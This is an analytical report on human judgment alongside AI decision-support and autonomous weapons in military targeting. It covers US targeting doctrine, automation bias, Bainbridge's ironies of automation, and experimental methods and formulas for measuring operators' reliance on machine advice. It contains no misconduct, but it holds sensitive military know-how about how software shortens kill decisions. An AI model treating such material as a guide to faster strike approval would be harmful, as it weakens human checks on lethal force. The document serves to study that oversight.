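# Human judgment alongside autonomous systems in military decisions: what helps it, what hinders it, and how to tell

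## What operators and autonomous systems each do in a military decision

Armed forces use machines to search for targets, recommend attacks and, with some weapons, carry them out. A machine that performs such a task without a person directing each step is an autonomous system. The operator is the person who supervises the system or acts on its output. Human judgment here means a person's own assessment of a situation and of what to do about it. It requires the information, time and authority to decide differently from the system.

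Software now does much of the work that comes before a shot. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, a mission-control platform, in all its combatant commands, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes the US admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools can turn processes of hours or days into seconds. Humans could still make every final decision with so few people, but each person would answer for a hundred times as much of the work. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio,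 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### One strike, from detection to engagement

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the most detailed public account of how US forces choose and attack targets. The Defense Department approved a new version in April 2026. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reading of internal documents, reports that the new version allows more use of AI in designating targets. The department has not released it, according to SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, so outsiders still have to work from the 2018 text.

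Staff plan some strikes in advance, which the doctrine calls deliberate targeting. Other targets turn up during operations and need a response within the day, which is dynamic targeting. Both follow six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In deliberate targeting, the steps mostly confirm earlier decisions, which can involve hundreds of people over months (Schraagen, 2024, *Bounded Autonomy*). In dynamic targeting, staff make the decisions as they go, for example after a drone's camera picks up a large vehicle beside a farm building.

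In the find step, staff decide whether to pursue the detection at once, hand it to the slower planning process, keep watching, or discard it and perhaps add the object to the no-strike list. Software can scan the video and flag the vehicle, and a person then decides whether the flag deserves attention. By then the software has already influenced the decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) observe in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a tool for prioritising targets affects which potential targets its user sees at all.

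The fix step establishes where the vehicle is and what it is. Staff need a positive identification, based on observed characteristics such as its appearance, electronic emissions or reply to a friend-or-foe signal. They also estimate how long the chance to attack will last. Machine-learning software can propose the identification by measuring how closely the vehicle matches labelled examples in its training data. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), Arthur Holland Michel's study of such software, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross with its own observations, contrasts two kinds of output. One only classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. The other gives 85% confidence that it is an enemy battle tank, adds that it poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. The second output combines an identification, a reading of intent and a plan of attack,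 and the single percentage does not show how well founded each of them is. A person has to assess each separately, and has to ask whether a farmyard in this region resembles the scenes in the training data.

Sensors then track the vehicle. Software can hold the track and raise an alert when the vehicle moves. If it loses the track, staff usually have to fix the vehicle's position again. A person still has to notice changes that affect the attack, such as a family coming out of the farmhouse.

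Most of the deciding happens in the step that the doctrine also calls "target". Operations staff first validate the vehicle by checking that it meets the commander's objectives, that the law of war and the rules of engagement permit the attack, and that no other restriction applies. They match a weapon to it, estimate collateral damage, assess the risk and put forward options. Someone with the authority then approves one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this step can take a long time because it has so many requirements, and they allow staff to work on it in parallel with the earlier steps.

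The two legal questions that matter most here are whether the vehicle is a lawful target (distinction) and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates (proportionality). Software can model the blast, estimate the harm to people nearby and suggest a smaller munition. In the ICRC's view, people must still make the legal determinations, and a commander who relies solely on one system's output is unlikely to meet the duty to assess information from all available sources. A numerical estimate of harm can't settle whether that harm is excessive, because civilian harm and military advantage are unlike things that someone has to weigh against each other. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that over-reliance on computational models can displace the contextual,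 qualitative judgement that proportionality needs.

To engage a target, the commander's staff send an order, which the crew or unit must receive and understand. They check the target's identification again before firing and keep checking during the attack in case something has changed. A machine can aim and guide the weapon, and some machines can also select the target and fire. Afterwards, staff assess the damage, often with software, and may recommend a second strike.

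Approval is therefore one act within one step, and much of what the approving officer knows comes from the earlier steps. The pressure to shorten those steps predates AI. The 2018 doctrine already allows for a single aircraft with its own sensors and weapons to complete the first five steps with much abbreviated coordination and approval.

### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision support system is software that analyses data to describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. A person may accept or reject what it offers. Forces can use these systems throughout the targeting process, whereas they use an autonomous weapon to carry out the attack. Schraagen quotes the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes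 weapons that an operator can override.

It also covers machines that contain no AI. In the 1970s, engineers developed the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, guns that defend warships at close range. Once a sailor switches the gun on, it searches for, tracks and fires at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits that operators have set, including friendly aircraft. A loitering munition such as the Harpy flies a search pattern over an area and dives on anything that matches a general class of target, such as enemy radars.

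Blanchard and Bruun explain that autonomous weapons and decision support systems can cause harm in different ways. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, it attacks unless something prevents it. If a decision support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before switching it on, and the danger is that circumstances change while the weapon is active. The user of a decision support system makes the assessment after the system produces its output, and the danger is that they accept the output instead of making an assessment.

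The same equipment may or may not act as an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself. *Stop Saying "AI"*, an article from February 2026, discusses a borderline case called "last mile targeting", in which AI may take over when a weapon loses its connection to its operator. Blanchard and Bruun write that decision-support software in effect becomes an autonomous weapon when operators passively approve whatever it recommends.

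A human is "in the loop" if the system needs their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if it acts unless they stop it. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or unsure and does nothing, the attack goes ahead only when they are on the loop. SoftwareSeni, a software company, interprets the unreleased 2026 doctrine as a move from in the loop to on the loop, with commanders holding a veto that they may have only seconds to use. Outsiders cannot confirm this interpretation without the text.

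### The four stages of automation

"In the loop" describes only the last moment before an attack. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a finer description by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The level of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does, can be high at one stage and low at the next. The model gives designers a basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent.

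Prével, Salatino and Lo Bue (2023), in *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines*, illustrate the first three stages with military simulations, in which automation generally improved performance:

- **Acquiring information.** Software places a marker over a possible tank in a drone's video.
- **Analysing it.** Software rates the threat from each aircraft near a ship and makes the dangerous ones stand out on the screen.
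- **Choosing an action.** Software lists the best pairings of friendly units with enemy ones. A Defense Department official described a similar use for generative AI, which might rank a list of targets and recommend which to strike first, with humans vetting the result, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026).
- **Carrying it out.** The Phalanx fires.

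The model shows a gap in the assurance that a human makes the final decision. An officer may keep full control of the fourth stage while software performs the first three, but then everything the officer could use to question the recommendation comes from the system that made it. Holland Michel's study, commissioned by the ICRC, describes the same effect. When one system merges several analyses into a single output, it removes steps that each used to involve a person, and the user decides only whether to rely on the system. That decision becomes harder as the system merges more steps.

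### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission and omission. An operator makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice, such as by approving a strike on a "tank" that the video shows to be a tractor. An operator makes an omission error by not acting because the machine gave no alert, as when a guard sees a small drone on a camera feed but does not report it, since the detection system has not flagged it. The ICRC warns that over-trust is especially likely when the output fits what the user already expects.

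Complacency is a related problem that concerns attention more than choice. After a month of correct labels from the software, an analyst stops comparing them with the raw video. This may not lead to an error, but if the software does fail, the analyst will probably miss it.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. A gunner who sees the software misidentify one vehicle and then trusts only the naked eye may hit more wrong targets than before. So a unit that often overrides its software is not necessarily exercising better judgment than one that seldom does.

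An assessor hopes to find calibrated reliance, which means that the operator follows the machine when it is likely to be right and overrides it when it is likely to be wrong. Such an operator might accept the software's label on a vehicle in open desert, where the software has tested well, but look again at the label on a vehicle under trees in a village, or in a sector where the enemy has set out decoys.

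Such discrimination depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a drone operator perceives a parked lorry, understands that it is handing out food, and anticipates that a crowd will gather. Software that draws a box around the lorry helps only with perceiving it. Operators also have a sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome through their own actions. This feeling may weaken when they press "confirm" on a strike that software has proposed, timed and aimed.

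### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to blame these errors on the job rather than on careless operators. The paper concerns industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates every task a machine can do and leaves people the tasks the designer can't work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

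Operators find it hard to take over from an automated system partly because they no longer practise the work it does. Physical skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback, and people recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must step in at once has no time to do this and acts on minimal information, usually when something has already gone wrong and the work calls for more skill than normal.

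Monitoring an autonomous system is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge argued that an operator who must check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so no person can verify it in real time. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But the engineers brought in the computer because they thought human judgment inadequate for the task, so the operator has no good basis for judging that.

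This carries over only partly to targeting. An officer who reviews recommendations does not take over a physical process, so the loss of manual skill matters less. The loss of knowledge should matter just as much, because an analyst who only reviews labels gets little practice at identifying vehicles from raw imagery. The argument about checking applies fully to software that fuses thousands of sensor readings. It applies less to proportionality, because nobody has fully specified what makes civilian harm excessive, so the officer can contribute something the software lacks. But the estimate of harm that the officer weighs may itself come from software.

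Bainbridge also proposed remedies, but they have drawbacks. If people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. The most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. Armed forces buy targeting software largely for speed, which puts its supervisors under that pressure.

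### When an approval is a judgment

A person's approval does not by itself show that they exercised judgment, since an officer who weighed the evidence and one who clicked through leave the same entry in the log. The ICRC asks that users be able to understand and challenge the output, check it against another source, take the time they need to deliberate, and disregard it in practice as well as on paper. Much of the debate about meaningful human control, the requirement that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to decide on its use and answer for it, concerns similar conditions. An investigator can check these conditions by finding out what the officer could see besides the recommendation, how many seconds passed before the approval, how often anyone in the unit refused, and what happened to those who did.

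## Choosing how to measure an operator's judgment

A targeting system's log shows which recommendations an operator approved. To tell whether the operator exercised judgment or approved them as a formality, an investigator also needs to know whether each recommendation was right and what the operator would have decided without it. In war, it often remains unknown whether a recommendation was right, and nobody records what the operator would have decided alone. Experimenters can establish both because they write the scenarios and can ask participants for an answer before showing them any advice. But the targets are invented, and most participants have never handled a weapon. Interviews and accident investigations examine real decisions, but with little of that control, so an assessor will usually want both kinds of evidence.

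### Experiments with an answer before and after the advice

In the most informative laboratory design, a participant judges a case alone, sees the machine's advice, and then keeps or changes that first answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment, in which 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In a military version, an analyst would label a vehicle in drone footage, see the software's label, and then label the vehicle again.

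The first answer matters because agreement alone is ambiguous. If the analyst thinks "tank" and the software also says "tank", nobody can tell from the approval whether the analyst relied on the software or on the footage. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. They calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the machine was right, the share in which the person switched to the machine's answer.
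- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the machine was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

An ideal operator would score 100% on both. The experiment's results show why an assessor has to read them together. Among people who saw advice without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues take to mean that they were good at recognising wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%, so the same people kept their first answer in 70% of the cases in which it was wrong. They held on to right and wrong answers about equally often, which looks more like stubbornness than discernment. A second group, for whom the software highlighted the words behind its advice, did a little better, keeping 69% of their right answers and 61% of their wrong ones.

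Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out two problems with asking for an answer before showing the advice: people may anchor on their first answer, and many real jobs include no independent first decision. An analyst whose screen shows the software's label from the start never forms an unaided view, so a test that asks for one may make the analyst look more independent than they are at work. The alternative is to show the case and the advice together, and to give a comparison group the same cases without advice. This shows how advice changes decisions on average, but not which people changed their minds. An assessor should ask for a first answer to learn whether operators can tell good advice from bad, and show the case and the advice together to learn how they will perform with a particular display.

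### Choice experiments, simulators and exercises

A choice experiment varies several features of a scene and estimates how much each one affects the decision. Marketing researchers developed the method to find out what makes people buy a product. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used it with Australian officer cadets, who watched filmed scenes and clicked to shoot a person or let the clip run out. In one series, the person wore a uniform or civilian clothes, carried a rifle or a camera, and had a correct label, a wrong label or no label. Each cadet saw six of the twelve possible versions, which the researchers selected so that they could still separate the effects of the three features.

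This is the method to choose when an assessor suspects that something specific, such as clothing or a confidence score, is swaying decisions. It needs short, simple scenes, so assessors learn little from it about how people cope with a cluttered picture over several hours. The Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds, and some cadets still felt no urgency.

Simulators and field exercises can test a crew at its usual consoles, with radio traffic, fatigue and a commander who wants an answer. Trainers can insert a wrong identification at a known moment and see who catches it. They can also freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask the crew where each aircraft is, what it is doing and what it will do next. Comparing the answers with the simulator's record measures the crew's situation awareness. This is worth doing even if the crew has made no mistakes, because a crew that has lost track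 of the situation can avoid mistakes by approving the machine's recommendations for as long as they are right.

Simulators are the best choice for questions about workload, teamwork and time pressure. But they are expensive, so few crews take part, and each run contains few machine errors. Crews also expect trainers to set traps, and may check more carefully than they would on an uneventful night shift.

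### Interviews and accident investigations

Researchers can use interviews to study decisions that would be impossible to stage. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, partly through work with fire commanders. The interviewer asks the operator to describe one demanding incident in which their own decisions mattered, and together they build a timeline. They then go back over each decision, covering what the operator saw and heard, what they expected to happen, and which other options they considered. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as what the operator would have done if the software had shown no label.

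When asked to explain a decision, an operator who exercised judgment can usually name cues other than the system's recommendation, such as the way a vehicle turned or the absence of an escort. If the account contains only the system's output and the procedure that followed, the approval may have been a formality. This kind of questioning is a form of cognitive task analysis, in which researchers observe and question skilled people to map the information and decisions that a job requires. An assessor can use the map to check whether a new display leaves out something that experienced analysts rely on.

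People forget, though, and they tidy up their stories, especially if a truthful answer could end a career, so interviewers should compare each account with logs and recordings. More seriously, operators can't describe errors they never discovered. An analyst who approved a strike on a misidentified tractor and never learned of the mistake will remember the strike as a routine success.

Researchers use repertory grid interviews to find out what people mean by a vague term such as "control". The interviewer presents three systems, perhaps a remotely piloted drone, a loitering munition and a ship's defensive gun, and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. Someone might answer that a person can call off the drone or the gun at any moment but not the munition. That answer becomes a scale from "can be called off" to "cannot", and the interviewee rates every system in the study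 on it. After several rounds, the researcher has a grid of ratings to compare with other people's. A dozen interviews may be enough to show that engineers and lawyers use the same word for different things, but the grids contain no evidence about what operators do.

Accident investigators have the richest record of single events, including voice tapes, console settings, orders, and sworn testimony. Their work shows how several small failures can combine, as in the shootdowns by the *Vincennes* and by Patriot batteries, and the weapons and fear are real. But investigators start from a disaster, so they may find that a crew trusted a wrong label for ninety seconds without knowing how many other crews did the same without harm. Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Accident reports are therefore a good source of hypotheses about what goes wrong, but a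 poor basis for estimating how often it does. Investigators can partly make up for this by examining the same unit's uneventful engagements in the same detail.

### Measures of how operators use advice

Most studies of advice count outcomes. The formulas are simple, but they answer different questions.

| Measure | Formula | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error rate (c) | Wrong recommendations that the operator followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | How many of the machine's mistakes get past the operator |
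| Rejection rate (a) | Correct recommendations that the operator rejected ÷ all correct recommendations | How often the operator spoils a right answer |
| Omission error rate | Unflagged events that the operator missed ÷ all events that the machine failed to flag | Whether the operator still looks when the machine is silent |
| Agreement fraction | Decisions that match the machine's ÷ all decisions | How often the two coincide, for whatever reason |
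| Switch fraction | Decisions that the operator changed to match the machine's ÷ all initial disagreements | How readily the operator gives way |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | How far a numerical estimate moves towards the machine's |

Weight of advice suits judgments of quantity. If an officer expects ten civilians in a building, the software estimates two and the officer settles on four, the weight is the officer's change of six divided by the initial gap of eight, or 0.75. The last three measures describe how much influence a machine has, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes from the harder problem of measuring whether the reliance was appropriate. To measure appropriateness, an assessor has to know when the machine was right and needs at least the first two rates in the table.

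### When adding a person increases errors

Those two rates also show whether the operator improves on the machine. Suppose the system is right in a proportion r of cases, and the choice has two options, so that rejecting wrong advice always produces the right answer. The person and machine together then go wrong in two ways. The machine errs and the person follows it, or the machine is right and the person overrules it:

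joint error = (1 − r)c + ra

Suppose a system is 95% accurate (r = 0.95) and its operator follows 60% of its wrong recommendations (c = 0.6) and rejects 5% of its correct ones (a = 0.05). Out of 10,000 recommendations, 500 are wrong, and the operator follows 300 of them. The other 9,500 are correct, and the operator rejects 475 of them. Together, the operator and system make 775 errors (7.75%), compared with 500 (5%) for the system alone. If the operator rejected only 1% of correct recommendations, the joint error rate would fall to 3.95%.

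A commission rate of 0.6 is realistic. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants corrected wrong AI advice only 40% of the time when it came without an explanation, and 38% when it came with one. Such an operator reduces errors only if a, the rate of mistakenly overruling the machine, is below (1 − r)(1 − c) ÷ r, the point at which the joint error equals the machine's own error. Here that limit is about 2.1%. It falls as the machine becomes more accurate, reaching 0.4% for a system that is 99% accurate.

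Schoeffer and colleagues use the same relationship to show that an operator who can't tell right advice from wrong will never beat a machine that is right more than half the time, however often they intervene. Rejecting 5% of recommendations at random, for instance, would raise the error rate in the example from 5% to 9.5%. They also show that an operator who rejects too many recommendations must do worse than the machine, even if they catch every one of its mistakes. For a 95% accurate system, the limit is 10% of recommendations. An assessor can check an operator's rejection rate against this limit in the field without knowing which recommendations were wrong, provided the accuracy figure holds there.

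The formula treats all errors as equally bad, so it doesn't show that the operator in the example should be removed. If every recommendation was to strike, the operator stopped 200 wrongful strikes and 475 legitimate ones. That is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrongful strike is at least 2.4 times as bad as a missed target, and most people would put the ratio far higher. An assessor should therefore report wrongful strikes and missed targets separately, and let whoever has the authority weigh them. The formula also overstates operators' performance when there are more than two options, because someone who rightly rejects "tank" may still choose the wrong alternative.

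### Separating ability from willingness to intervene

An operator may let a machine's mistakes through because they can't see them or because they hesitate to act on their doubts. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on telling a signal from noise, separates the two. Let the signal be a wrong recommendation. A hit is a wrong recommendation that the operator rejects, so the hit rate H is 1 − c. A false alarm is a correct recommendation that the operator rejects, so the false-alarm rate F is a. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, and then:

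sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: k = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A sensitivity of zero means that the operator can't tell good advice from bad. A positive k means the operator is reluctant to reject advice, and a negative k means the operator is ready to reject it. Many papers call this quantity c, which is easy to confuse with the commission rate. Rates of 0 and 1 are common in short tests and make z infinite, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding half a case to each count. With ten hits on ten wrong recommendations, H becomes 10.5 ÷ 11 instead of 1.

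The operator in the example has a sensitivity of about 1.4 and a bias of about 0.95, so they have some ability to spot mistakes and are reluctant to intervene. A commander could not cut the joint error from 7.75% to 3.95% just by telling this operator to overrule the machine less, because the operator would then also catch fewer mistakes. If rejections of correct advice fell to 1% and sensitivity stayed the same, the commission rate would rise to about 82% and the joint error would be 5.1%. Even the best possible threshold would only bring it down to 4.8%. To reach 3.95%, the operator needs a sensitivity of about 2.1, which takes better information or better training. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between losses caused by following the machine too often or too rarely and losses caused by being unable to tell the cases apart.

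How reluctant an operator should be to reject a system's advice depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a threshold for how many times as likely the evidence should be if the advice is wrong than if it is right before the operator rejects it. The best threshold is the odds that the advice is right, multiplied by the ratio of the cost of rejecting right advice to the cost of following wrong advice, with each cost including the lost benefit of the opposite choice. For a 95% accurate system, the odds are 19 to 1. If both errors are equally bad, the operator should reject advice only on evidence at least 19 times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right. If following wrong advice is 19 times as bad as rejecting right advice, evidence only slightly more likely when the advice is wrong is enough.

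Assessors can also define the signal as the target itself, which reveals changes that don't show up in overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. An analyst with the same tendency might make no more mistakes than before, but more of those mistakes would be reports of tanks that weren't there.

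A lower threshold isn't necessarily a fault, though. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) explains that a rational operator with a useful aid has a lower threshold when the machine indicates a target and a higher one when it does not. An assessor should therefore calculate the bias separately for each kind of output, and object only if it shifts further than the machine's reliability justifies.

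Douer and Meyer also propose a measure of the person's share in the outcome and apply it to a simplified autonomous weapon. They take the uncertainty that remains about the operator's action once the machine's classification is known, and divide it by the uncertainty beforehand. A value of 0 means that the machine's output fully predicts the operator's action, and 1 means that it doesn't help predict it at all. A designer can use the measure to see that a proposed role would leave the person with almost no influence. But an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem by assuming that the operator is rational and knows the machine's capabilities, which someone assessing real operators can't assume.

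### Measuring the sense of agency

Researchers can ask operators how responsible they feel, but people may give the answer that sounds right. Intentional binding is an indirect measure. People tend to perceive the time between an action and its result as shorter when they acted voluntarily than when something else moved their body, so a shorter perceived interval suggests a stronger sense of agency.

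*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in 31 Belgian military cadets, who decided whether to attack enemies on a simulated radar display. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after a cadet confirmed the choice with a key press, and the cadet estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The researchers subtracted the estimates from the average true delay of 500 milliseconds, so a cadet whose estimates averaged 380 would score 120. A higher score indicates stronger binding. After each block of trials, cadets also rated their responsibility from −100 to 100.

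The two measures can disagree, as they did in this experiment, and then it is hard to know which to believe. The tone followed every decision, including decisions not to attack, so the estimates were more about a key press and a sound than about the deaths the decision represented. A sense of agency also differs from judgment, since an officer can feel wholly responsible for an approval that took two seconds. Binding is useful for comparing two interfaces across a group of people, together with a direct question and a record of what they decided, but it would be a poor basis for assessing one operator.

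### How measurements mislead

Much of the trouble with these measures comes from the choice of denominator. The operator in the example followed 60% of the wrong recommendations, but wrongly followed only 3% of all recommendations. Both figures are correct, and a supplier would naturally prefer the second. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments to clarify these measures, yet its appendix divides cases of over-reliance by all initial disagreements, including those in which the machine was right. By that formula, operators seem to improve whenever the machine does, even if they catch no more of its mistakes. The appendix also inverts the formula for weight of advice. An assessor should recalculate rates from the raw counts and be suspicious of any report that omits them.

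It is also easy to confuse the share of shots that were correct with the share of cases calling for a shot in which the person fired. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues do so in their account of the first round of their experiment. Their chart sorts decisions by what the cadets did, and shows that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were correct, against 68.9% of decisions to shoot. They interpret these figures as if they were sorted by what the cadets should have done, and conclude that the cadets hesitated to pull the trigger. Overall accuracy was 77.6%, which is possible only if the cadets fired about 68% of the time. Out of 1,000 decisions, that gives 680 shots, of which 469 were right, and 320 decisions to hold fire, of which 308 were right. So the cadets fired in 469 of the 481 cases that called for it (97%), and in 211 of the 519 that did not (41%). A commander who relied on the paper's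 conclusion might train them to shoot sooner, although their more common error was shooting when they should have held fire.

An operator can have a high rate of agreement with software without deferring to it, though the two are often confused. Suppose an officer never looks at the software and is right 90% of the time, while the software is right 95% of the time. If there are two options and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 86% of cases, so an 86% approval rate would not be evidence of rubber-stamping. Agreement also doesn't measure how good the operator's decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues show that people who follow 70% of the advice from a 70% accurate system can be anywhere from 40% to 100% accurate, depending on which recommendations they follow.

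A different error is to read a small study's "we found no significant effect" as "there is no effect". The second round of the Australian experiment had 27 cadets, or about 108 decisions for each type of label. At that size, chance alone can move the difference between two types of label by some 12 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment could easily miss a label that misled people in one case out of ten. Salatino and colleagues report no significant effect of automation on how often their 31 cadets attacked, but the p-value was .07, which leaves the question open. Before accepting that something makes no difference, an assessor should decide how large a difference would matter and check that the study's margin of error rules it out.

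The participants are seldom soldiers. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do short online tasks). Soldiers might check a machine more carefully, because they know what a tank looks like, or less carefully, because they have learned to follow procedures and orders. Results from civilians can't show which. They are more useful for comparing two displays than for predicting a military error rate.

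Experiments also don't put lives at stake. The people who judged hotel reviews earned 12 cents for each correct answer. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them, which suggests that real stakes could improve performance. But fear and the prospect of blame might push an operator to let the machine decide. Researchers can't ethically test this, so evidence about real consequences has to come from interviews and investigations.

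Finally, machines in experiments fail far more often than anyone would tolerate in the field. Schemmer and colleagues used software that was 86% accurate but selected the cases so that its advice was wrong half the time. Half the labels in the Australian experiment were wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Researchers do this because, at 95% accuracy, a session of 16 cases would contain less than one error on average. But people adapt to the machine they have. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on highly capable systems and too little on weaker ones. Operators who see a mistake every few minutes will probably stay more alert than those who see one a month, so laboratory experiments are likely to understate the commission rate and overstate the rejection rate. An assessor who combines laboratory rates with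 the accuracy of a much better machine in the joint-error formula will get a meaningless answer.

It is better to make errors as rare in the test as they are in service, even though this makes testing more expensive. An operator who handles 200 recommendations from a 95% accurate system will meet about ten wrong ones. Even if they catch all ten, their true commission rate could still be as high as 26%, so a reliable estimate takes many operators or many sessions. Researchers can also run a long session with a single failure near the end and count how many operators notice it. Each operator then provides only one data point, but it comes after hours of correct advice, when a real failure would be hardest to catch.

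## Testing whether operators follow or reject a machine's advice

Recent experiments on target identification seem to give conflicting results about how readily people follow a machine. In one pair of experiments, people gave up their own answer about two times in three when a robot contradicted it. In another study, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed wrong advice in only 4% of trials. Australian cadets made about as many correct decisions to shoot or hold fire whether the software's labels were right, wrong or missing. The results differ partly because the researchers divided by different totals. The rest of the conflict comes from differences in the tasks and the people, which an assessor can also look for in a military unit.

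### Advice about something people can no longer see

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest rates, from two simulated drone-strike experiments with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online. Each participant saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot agreed or disagreed, the participant answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

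Each person did this 12 times and never learned whether an answer was right. The robot said when it introduced itself that it could make mistakes. It could not process the photographs, and the researchers had programmed it to disagree half the time, regardless of the correct answer.

When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and online participants in 67.3%. When it agreed, almost everyone kept their answer. Decisions to fire or withdraw followed the same pattern, with reversals in 61.9% and 66.7% of cases. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's announcement of the results, reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, but this applies only to the trials in which the robot disagreed. Over all trials, the students' accuracy fell from 72% to about 63%.

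The reversal rate alone would produce a large fall. If p is the share of first answers that are right, and people reverse a share s of their answers regardless of whether they are right, then:

accuracy after disagreement = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

For the students, p was 0.721 and s was 0.583, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 46%. Their actual accuracy was 53.8%, which, combined with s, implies that they reversed about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones. So they had some ability to tell when they needed help, but they still gave up more than half of their correct identifications because of a robot's random advice.

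The online experiment is harder to interpret. The formula predicts 45% accuracy, but Holbrook and colleagues report 41.3%. Accuracy could fall that far only if people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but their statistical model shows the opposite pattern, and its estimates imply an accuracy of roughly 52%. The 41.3% figure may be a mistake, so the reversal rate is the safer result to cite from this experiment.

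"Overtrust" fairly describes the outcome, but the participants weren't necessarily careless. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and anyone who believes that should usually switch to the robot's answer. The robot disagreed with them half the time, which suggested that one of the two was guessing, because two independent judges who are both better than chance will agree more than half the time. But participants couldn't tell from this which one was guessing, and since their average confidence was about 55 out of 100, they might well have suspected themselves. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they don't show whether people would have deferred as readily to another person.

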